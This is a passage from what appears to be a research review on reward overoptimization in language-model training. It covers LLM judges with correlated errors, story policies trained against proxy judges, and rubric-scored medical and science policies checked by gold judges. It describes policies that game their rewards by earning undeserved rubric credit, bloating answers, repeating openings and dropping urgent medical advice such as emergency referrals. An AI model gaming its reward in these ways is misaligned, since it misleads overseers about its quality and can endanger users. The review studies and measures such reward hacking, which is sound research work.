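An experimenter could use a gold judge that had no part in labeling the training data. GPT-4.1, from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, was such a judge, but it missed the Llama policy's exploitation. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy on the benchmark GPT-4.1 judged, although gpt-oss-120b had rated them highly too. Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting models explain this difference. Some of what the Qwen policies learned may also have worked on gpt-oss-120b but not on GPT-4.1, in which case GPT-4.1's lower scores would have been a useful warning.

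Judges from different companies tend to make the same errors, which limits the protection gained by using several. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

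With an error rate p for both judges and an error correlation ρ, the chance that the second judge is wrong when the first is wrong is

p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60.

If one of these judges supplied the reward and another served as gold, the gold judge would miss about 60% of the first judge's mistakes on text not optimized against either judge. On optimized text, the overlap could be lower, because training a policy against one judge selects for that judge's mistakes whether or not other judges share them. But it could also be higher, because a weakness that comes from how language models process text in general may be common to many judges and easy for a policy to find.

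Part of the correlation could come from pairs that are hard or mislabeled. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the results of smaller open-weight judges, and the correlation among frontier judges on this benchmark barely changed. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07. A weaker model may therefore be useful as a second judge because it makes different mistakes, although it makes many more of them. On these 400 pairs, a vote among six frontier and five small judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

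Larger panels have the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one statement follows from another, with 100 human annotations per question as the gold standard. The nine judges gave about as much information as two independent judges would, and the panel did not perform meaningfully better than its best member.

The policy's errors can also overlap with the judge's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used answer keys as gold and found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. Liu and colleagues' policies are all much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Shared errors of this kind inflate gold scores even without optimization, so both the start and the end of a curve may be too high.

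### The human ratings that nobody collected

Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings at any checkpoint. The only human evidence is the researchers' own reading, which showed what the Llama policy had learned but not when people would have started to like its answers less. That decline could have begun at any point from early in training to the acceleration after step 700. There is even less human evidence for the two Qwen policies trained with reasoning judges.

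A failure this large would have been cheap to detect. If people preferred a late checkpoint to the starting model in only 10% of comparisons, 20 comparisons would distinguish its win rate from 50% about 99% of the time at the 5% significance level. At AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents per comparison, 20 comparisons for each of ten checkpoints cost $60, while a training run with a reasoning judge used 64 A100 processors for about 120 hours. Twenty comparisons would be too few to detect a small decline, but they could show roughly when a policy had stopped answering its users.

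## Creative writing scored by a judge trained on reader votes

Liu and colleagues used an off-the-shelf language model as the gold-standard judge. Raychev and colleagues, whose policies wrote short stories, also used a language model, but they trained theirs on human readers' votes.

### From Reddit votes to story-writing policies

The votes come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) turned these votes into a dataset of story pairs. The stories in each pair answer the same prompt, have at least 10 votes each, and differ in vote count by at least 25%. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the dataset includes only pairs in which the newer story has more votes. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the pairs that met these conditions,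 so the team removed pairs until length favored neither story.

Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to pick the story with more votes. The resulting gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The team then used it to relabel about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and trained proxy judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels. Each size came in two versions. The direct judge gives its verdict immediately and was trained by supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first and was trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts.

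Each proxy judge then supplied the preferences for online DPO. The policies, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each wrote two stories per prompt. The judge compared them in both orders, and the team discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

Each link in this chain loses some agreement. The 4-billion-parameter (4B) reasoning judge matches the gold judge on 83% of pairs. If the two judges' errors were independent, it would match the readers' votes on

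0.79 × 0.83 + 0.21 × 0.17 ≈ 69% of pairs.

The true figure is higher if both judges err mainly on the same close pairs.

### What the Elo ratings measure

Every ten steps, the team saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold judge and the proxy judge each compared stories from different checkpoints, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. If two checkpoints have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win a share of comparisons equal to

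1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

This formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change its result. The team fitted proxy and gold ratings separately, so the two scales have no common zero. A proxy rating of 1,800 next to a gold rating of 800 doesn't mean the proxy overrates the policy by 1,000 points. The scales can also differ in spread, because a judge that nearly always picks the same winner produces wider gaps between ratings than one whose verdicts are more evenly split.

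Ratings also depend on which checkpoints are in the comparison. The 4B policy trained with the 4B direct judge peaks at a gold rating of 961 in one set of comparisons and at 1,488 in a larger set. Win rates calculated from rating differences within one set are easier to interpret.

### The decline under reasoning judges

A 4B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge shows the clearest overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, its proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These differences imply that the proxy would prefer the later stories in 72% of comparisons and the gold judge would prefer the earlier ones in 85%.

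Single ratings are noisy. The gold rating was 577 at step 450 and 501 at step 460, both far below the peak. By step 460, the policy had fallen slightly behind the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf 4B reasoning judge. Fine-tuning the judge raised the peak by 260 points, but a developer who then trained for the full 460 steps would have gained nothing by the gold standard.

Raychev and colleagues compared direct and reasoning judges in eight matched settings. All the gold ratings here are on the same scale:

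| Policy | Judge | Direct judge's lead in peak gold rating (95% interval) | Win rate implied by the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

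Training with the direct judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. The intervals reflect only the limited number of story comparisons. They don't include variation between random seeds, because each setting has one training run per judge.

Policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for the others. Some loss is almost inevitable because the peak is the highest of about 47 noisy ratings and the final rating is one of them, so the 60-point loss may be largely noise. The four best runs with direct judges all peaked at step 420 or later, so they had little time left to decline.

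### Reasoning, or the way the judges learned it

On the fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judge matched the gold labels more often than the direct judge at every size. Choosing a judge by this test would have led to the worse policy in seven of the eight settings.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite, but their successful reasoning judges were first trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge produces no reasoning to copy, so they trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone. That method also led to a decline in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

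The studies also differ in that Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned before answering, while Raychev and colleagues' answered directly. In each study, the more successful judges were of the same type as the gold judge, so their success may come partly from sharing its errors. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned judge may fall back on the preferences of the model it started from when scoring unfamiliar text, and that the direct judges may have such preferences in common. They propose comparing the gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B on human-written stories and on stories from early and late in training. Adding a second gold judge, one that reasons, would show whether the ranking of reasoning and direct judges depends on the gold judge's type.

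Fein and colleagues found that reasoning lowered judges' agreement with readers' votes from 78% to 72%. This doesn't show that reasoning is simply bad for judging fiction, because their reasoning judges had learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1. Imitation also helped little in Raychev and colleagues' work, where copying the reasoning of a 32B model raised a 4B judge's accuracy on gold labels from 60.0% to 64.7%, while GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

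### Accuracy on a fixed set and usefulness as a reward

Accuracy and usefulness also diverged during the training of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with seven checkpoints of the 4B reasoning judge. The judge's accuracy on gold labels rose steadily across these checkpoints, from 59.7% to 82.3%, but the step 250 checkpoint, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy under the gold standard than the final one did. They trained only one policy per checkpoint, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the wider pattern.

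The mathematics of DPO shows how a more accurate judge can do more harm. Let Δ measure how much more the policy favors the better story of a pair over the worse one than the reference model does. The loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the judge picks the better story and −log σ(−βΔ) if it picks the worse one, where σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of regularization. The gradients of the two losses differ by

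β∇Δ.

Each time the judge picks the worse story, training pushes the policy away from whatever distinguishes the better one. These mistakes largely cancel out when they are scattered, but add up when they concern the same feature.

Suppose one judge errs at random on 20% of pairs. A policy trained on its labels still improves, at about 60% of the speed it would with perfect labels. A second judge errs on only 10% of pairs, but always because the worse story ends with a moral and the better one doesn't. A policy trained on this judge's labels learns to add morals. At first, this makes pairs in which only one story has a moral more common, so the second judge's error rate rises while the first judge's stays at 20%.

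*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if its numerical scores are nearly equal. Online DPO uses only the judge's verdicts, so the proof can't directly explain the results with stories.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally produced better policies, although models of similar accuracy could produce quite different ones. Frick, Li and colleagues tested this relationship with human raters as the gold standard in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences best predicted its policy's human rating, with a correlation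 of up to 0.80. Scores on RewardBench, a popular benchmark, correlated negatively with the human ratings.

With nine models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest of many correlations the team calculated. Four of the nine policies rated no higher than the original Llama, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters). Frick and colleagues also used offline DPO, which uses the reward model once to label answers from the starting model and never to score the policy's later output. That may be why accuracy on ordinary answers predicted the outcome better than it did for Raychev and colleagues, whose judges scored stories that optimization had already changed.

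### Larger policies peaked sooner

With the 4B reasoning judge, gold ratings peaked earlier for the larger policies. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies reached their highest gold ratings near the end of training, the 4B policy near step 320, and the 8B policy near step 130. The 8B policy also had the highest peak of the four. A developer who reused the 4B policy's best stopping point for the 8B policy would train about 190 steps too long.

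Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected where the gold score peaked, but they measured the peak in KL divergence. A larger policy may move further with each step, which would make the two results compatible. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though their data don't establish the cause.

Increasing policy size alone doesn't make the peak come earlier. With the 4B direct judge, the 8B policy peaked at step 450 with the highest gold rating in the study. Larger reasoning judges also delayed the decline. The 4B policy peaked at step 460 with an 8B reasoning judge and at step 440 with a 14B one.

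The best way to divide a fixed number of parameters between policy and judge depended on the type of judge. Raychev and colleagues scored each run by the average of its five highest gold ratings. With direct judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge scored higher (1,645) than a 4B policy and an 8B judge (1,513). With reasoning judges, the 4B policy and 8B judge scored higher (1,488 compared with 1,402).

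### Varying the strength of regularization

In DPO, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. If the scaling laws of Gao and colleagues hold here, lowering β far enough should move the policy past the point where its gold score peaks and starts to fall.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found this pattern in offline DPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, tested seven values of β, and used GPT-4 as the gold standard. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a small β did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

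Raychev and colleagues found no such fall in their online experiment, which used a direct judge and five values of β from 0.1 down to 0.002. The peak gold rating was 357 with the strongest regularization and 1,122 with the weakest, which was the best of the five settings. Weaker regularization did not always help, since β = 0.02 did slightly better than β = 0.01. On this evidence, values below 0.002 are worth trying.

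The experiment is a weak test of the KL account because its runs ended at step 260. The 4B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge was still improving at step 260 and began to decline only after step 320. It declined even with β = 0.02, ten times the value that worked best with the direct judge, so β alone doesn't determine whether a run will decline.

The KL measurements don't resolve the question either. The recorded values are 0.061 at the peak for β = 0.1 and 0.887 for β = 0.002, but Raychev and colleagues warn that these are smoothed values from an old analysis file. Some recorded values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, and the final ratings have no KL value. The team therefore declines to derive a safe limit on divergence from these measurements.

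The paper also doesn't specify whether the divergence values are totals for a whole story or averages per token. A total of 0.887 nats is less than the divergence produced by picking the best of eight samples, so the policy would probably still be on the rising part of the curve. An average of 0.887 nats per token would add up to more than 600 nats for a 700-token story, far beyond the peaks that Gao and colleagues measured.

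### Would readers agree with the gold judge?

The gold judge represents human readers only indirectly, because the people whose votes trained it voted on human-written stories and never saw the policies' stories. Their votes also reflect more than quality. In the *LitBench* preprint, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) note that social motives influence voting and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

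Fein and colleagues tested whether a model trained on these votes also predicts people's preferences among model-written stories. For each of 40 prompts, their reward model ranked 64 stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Crowdworkers preferred the highest-ranked story to the lowest-ranked one 56.4% of the time. The same type of model had matched readers' votes on 78% of pairs of human-written stories. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one person's choice is noisier than a vote total. Even so, 56.4% is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, though the stories compared were at opposite ends of the model's ranking.

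There may be a more general bias toward model-written prose. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges and reward models on picking the best of four stories, with human-verified choices as the gold standard. The best existing model was right 66.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and existing reward models tended to favor model-written stories over human-written ones. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge wasn't tested, but it was trained only on human-written stories, so it had no examples of what readers dislike in a model's writing.

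In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stored stories from the policy's peak began with the same line. This suggests a problem that the gold ratings don't capture. A judge that compares two stories at a time is unlikely to penalize the repetition, especially if both stories begin that way, but someone who read ten of them would notice it immediately.

Raychev and colleagues also had another judge, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the peaks of the direct-judge and reasoning-judge runs. The direct-judge policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%, which the team calls inconclusive. But the result is hard to reconcile with the size of the gold judge's preference:

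| Judge used in training (4B policy) | Win rate implied by gold ratings | Win rate under Qwen3-235B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 69% | 42.5% (28.5% to 57.8%) |
| 14B | 82% | 62.5% (47.0% to 75.8%) |

Both implied win rates lie above the corresponding intervals. The gold ratings are also uncertain, so the margins could be smaller than they appear, but Qwen3-235B's judgments give little support to the large advantage in the gold judge's ratings. The comparison cannot show which judge is closer to readers' opinions.

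Human ratings of the stored stories could answer this at little cost. The most useful comparison would be between stories from steps 320 and 460 of the 4B policy's run with the 4B reasoning judge. The gold ratings predict that people would prefer the earlier stories 85% of the time, and the proxy ratings predict 28%. A hundred comparisons would give a standard error of at most 5 points, enough to distinguish these predictions. A result near 85% would confirm overoptimization by human standards. A result near 50% would suggest that the gold judge had penalized changes that readers don't care about, and a result near 28% would mean that the gold judge was wrong, not the proxy.

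People could also compare the peaks of the direct-judge and reasoning-judge runs. If they preferred one of them 69% of the time, as the gold ratings imply for the 4B judges, about 50 comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

Checks of this size are feasible for fiction. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of outputs from a trained 4B policy and the original Qwen3-4B, and they preferred the trained policy's output 70.5% of the time. The test covered only the final policy. To detect repetition like that in Raychev and colleagues' stories, raters would also need to read several stories from each checkpoint together, because they can't spot a shared opening line from one story.

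## Rubric-scored training checked by independent judges

Raychev and colleagues' judges gave one verdict on each pair of stories, so the team could see that a policy had gone wrong but not which quality the judge had misjudged. A rubric splits the grade into separate criteria, so a second judge can check the score on each one.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Someone, usually a language model, writes a list of criteria for each training prompt and gives each one a weight. The policy answers the prompt without seeing the list. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

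R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the ones worth 5 and 2 earns 0.7. A criterion can also describe a fault, in which case avoiding the fault earns the credit.

Splitting the grade into criteria reduces noise if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for criterion weights w, the variance of the reward's error then falls by a factor of (Σw)²/Σw², which is 10 for ten equally weighted criteria. Splitting does not help if the judge is too lenient on every criterion, and rubrics did not stop policies from exploiting Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judge.

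Rubric rewards fail in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters, such as whether a recommended dose is safe. A more accurate judge reduces the first error but not the second, because it can still give full marks to an answer with a dangerous dose if no criterion covers dose safety.

Omissions from a rubric can hide overoptimization, just as errors shared by the training and gold judges can. If both judges score the same criteria, the gap between their scores reflects only differences in how they apply those criteria, so a policy can get worse in ways the rubric omits while both curves rise. To detect that decline, the gold judge must use different criteria or no rubric.

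### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured undeserved credit by training the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). The policy was trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts. For the gold standard, the unanimous verdicts of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same criteria replaced the training judge's marks.

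Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it wrongly credited 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science. The panel judged that the starting policy met only about 25% of the medical criteria and 30% of the science ones, so GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited roughly 14% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science.

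With the weak judge, the training score rose almost to the end of the run in both subjects, but the panel's score levelled off around step 250. The team also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, which GPT-4.1 marked. All scores below are percentages:

| Step | Panel, medicine, weak judge | Panel, science, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
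|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 30.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 35.3 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 35.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The panel's scores level off more than they fall. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, based on the scores listed in the paper. (The paper itself puts the loss at a quarter.) The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at step 350 and barely declined. Each configuration had only one training run, so drops of one or two points are weak evidence on their own.

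The exploitation is clearer in the marks for individual criteria. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The share also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge. Part of the rise may occur because the policy runs out of criteria it can really meet, so a larger share of the new credit is undeserved.

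The team used GPT-5.4 to describe the judge's mistake in each of 53,447 cases. In 36% the answer met only part of a compound criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

#### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

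A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a diagnostic that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses y, and compared how probable the policy found each response with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt, rubric)], per token.

Δ is at most zero on average, and −Δ estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy's answers with and without the rubric. As Δ rises toward zero, the policy answers more as it would if it could read the rubric.

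The panel scored this target highly. The starting model scored 75% on the medical prompts when it could read the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never exceeded 38% without it. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because any two curves that climb early and then flatten will correlate strongly. Δ and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run. For the three policy sizes trained on medicine with the weak judge, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13 points of panel score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the peak of the training score.

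#### Experts and the panel

The only human ratings are experts' marks on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, about 3,200 in each of medicine and science. People did not rate the trained policies. Mahmoud and colleagues scored each judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on passes and on fails, which counts both missed and false verdicts. Panel members scored 79 to 81, GPT-4o-mini 75 to 76, and gpt-oss-120b 80.

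By this test, the strong training judge was as accurate as the panel members that checked it. Some of the panel's unanimous rejections, which covered a fifth of the strong judge's new credits, may therefore be the panel's mistakes. There is stronger evidence that the weak judge is less accurate, though the gap is smaller by the experts' marks than by the panel's.

### Dropping criteria at random

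In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper decline, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical or science rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to held-out prompts from the hardest part of HealthBench or from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions.

Both judges scored responses to these test prompts on the same criteria, none of which appeared in the training rubrics. The gap between the judges therefore reflects only differences in how they score, while the gold curve also shows whether what the policy learned from the training rubrics carries over to new ones.

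In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell 21.5 points, to about 46%, by step 600, when GPT-4o-mini still credited 90% of the criteria.

No human ratings confirm the decline, but the outputs make it believable. Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran into the length limit. A constant bias in Claude could not make the gold score fall, but a bias that grew as the answers took on this style could. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by planting known biases in the judge.

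Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave a random fraction f of the criteria out of the reward at each step. All 16 answers to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, so the comparison among them stays fair. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, an answer's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, which makes no difference after rescaling. But the lead also becomes noisier, with variance

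f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where δₖ is the answer's mark on criterion k minus the group's average mark. Suppose an answer leads its group by 4 points and f is one half. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, its variance is 4. If it comes from four criteria equally, the variance is 1. Dropout therefore blurs the reward for tricks that satisfy a single criterion more than the reward for broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

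| Gold score (%) | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, no dropout | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Peak, half of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 69.8 |
| Average over steps 400–600, no dropout | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Same steps, 30% dropped | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| Same steps, half dropped | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With half of the criteria dropped, the science policy still lost 16.4 points by step 600. Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have produced a policy about ten points better than the late dropout average. The method is most useful to developers who have no gold judge to help them decide when to stop.

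The medical gains may be noise, but the 7-point science gain is less likely to be. Almost every configuration had only one run, but the team trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half of the criteria dropped. Those two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1% over the late steps, compared with 23.2% without dropout, and the paper's reported 3-point gain comes from the better run.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout because one copy can keep rewarding a trick after the other is dropped. At f = 0.5, independent dropout removes both copies a quarter of the time, while dropping similar criteria together does so half the time. Dropping them together gave a higher late gold score than independent dropout in all six comparisons that Yang and colleagues list, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy,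 where independent dropout had been 1.1 points ahead in an earlier pair of runs.

### How the judge marks the list

Both of these teams had the judge mark the whole rubric in one call. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that choice, along with whether the judge gives a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, and whether it writes its critique before or after the verdict. They trained two small policies with each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, and tested every resulting policy on four benchmarks, which gave 16 comparisons per choice.

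GRPO learns nothing from tied rewards, so the team measured ties in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have identical rewards. If six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a rate of 53.6%. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all the answers earn the same reward.

- **Ratings** produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in all eight settings and better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. Coin tosses would do as well 23% of the time. With gpt-oss-20b alone, ratings won seven of eight.
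- **Giving the verdict before the critique** produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, counting ties for first place.
- **Marking all criteria in one call** produced the better policy in only 6 of 16. With the 3-billion-parameter judge and the Qwen3 policy, it raised the tie rate on science prompts from 26.3% to 63.6% and the uniformity rate from 2.6% to 33.8%.

The result for critiques is surprising, since Wahi's judge improved when it gave its reasons before its score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a wrong critique and then give a verdict that matches it. Ties can't explain the result, because the 3-billion-parameter judge produced more of them in all four settings when it gave its verdict first. Many of the differences between policies are also about the same size as the variation between repeated runs.

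More accurate grading didn't reliably train better policies. In all four settings, gpt-oss-20b graded less accurately when it used ratings, but using ratings usually trained the better policy. Accuracy was measured as agreement with three stronger models, and the study reports no human ratings. As the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b graded the finished policies' test answers against the benchmarks' own rubrics. These are final scores, so they don't show whether a policy had passed its peak during training.

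In the study's best-of-n curve, a judge with access to the rubric picked the best of 4 to 40 answers, and gpt-oss-120b graded the winner against the same rubric. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points at n = 4 to 17.2 at n = 40. The gold score was thus still rising at n = 40, or 2.7 nats of KL divergence, though neither judge would have penalized a fault the rubric omits.

### What the rubric leaves out

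Mahmoud and colleagues tested for omissions by having the same three panel models make comparisons with and without the rubric. On 500 medical prompts, the panel compared the starting model with the final policy trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. Since the panel was the same, the reversal comes from what it was asked to assess.

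Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The log-probability diagnostic gave no warning because it also depends on the rubric. It kept improving until the end of the strong-judge runs.

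However, the instructions for the judges without a rubric steered them toward shorter answers. The instructions listed conciseness as a quality to score and told the judges to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That is sensible for medical advice, but human raters might have penalized long answers less, since AlpacaFarm's raters tended to prefer them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the gold judge to grade the results against two sets of HealthBench criteria. The score on criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000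 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

Neither set of criteria was used in training. A fresh rubric is therefore not enough to expose an omission if it mostly rewards inclusion too, as about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's conversation-specific rubrics does. The choice of gold rubric also affects when the decline appears. In retrained versions of the policy, the score on the physicians' agreed criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps:

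| Experiment | Gold judge | Criteria the gold judge marked | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine, weak judge | Panel of three | Same as the training judge's | Flat from about step 250 |
| Same run | GPT-4.1 | HealthBench, conversation-specific | Fell after step 200 |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HealthBench-Hard | Fell after about step 240 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ResearchQA | Fell after about step 200 |
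| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | HealthBench, physicians' agreed criteria | Down 20 points by step 50 |

The step numbers are only loosely comparable because the policies, training judges and batch sizes differ. But a developer relying on any of the other gold measures might have trained for 150 steps or more after answers began to get worse by the physicians' agreed criteria.

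#### Missing criteria or a bad sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of it to summing the marks, which lets a policy offset a missed diagnosis with several easy points. When the team edited the starting model's answers, adding a mention of a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

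The proposed fix groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has four criteria of equal weight. If the policy meets each of the other three half the time, improving its chance of meeting the fourth earns half as much as it would under a plain sum. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the same improvement earns 2.9 times as much as under a plain sum. The policy therefore gains more from completing a nearly finished group than from meeting criteria scattered across groups.

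Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised the final score on the physicians' agreed criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the starting model's 54.1. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall grade did slightly better, at 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter had almost no effect. Summing the criterion scores is therefore part of the problem, but most of the loss remains, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still apply.

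Removing the rubric altogether makes the result depend on the judge. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model when it reached a clear decision:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The two judges agree about medicine and writing but reach opposite conclusions about science. Only human raters could settle which judge is right about science, and the team collected no new ratings. It did compare DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks with physicians' existing marks on other models' answers. The judge's agreement score was 0.62, and the average physician's was 0.65.

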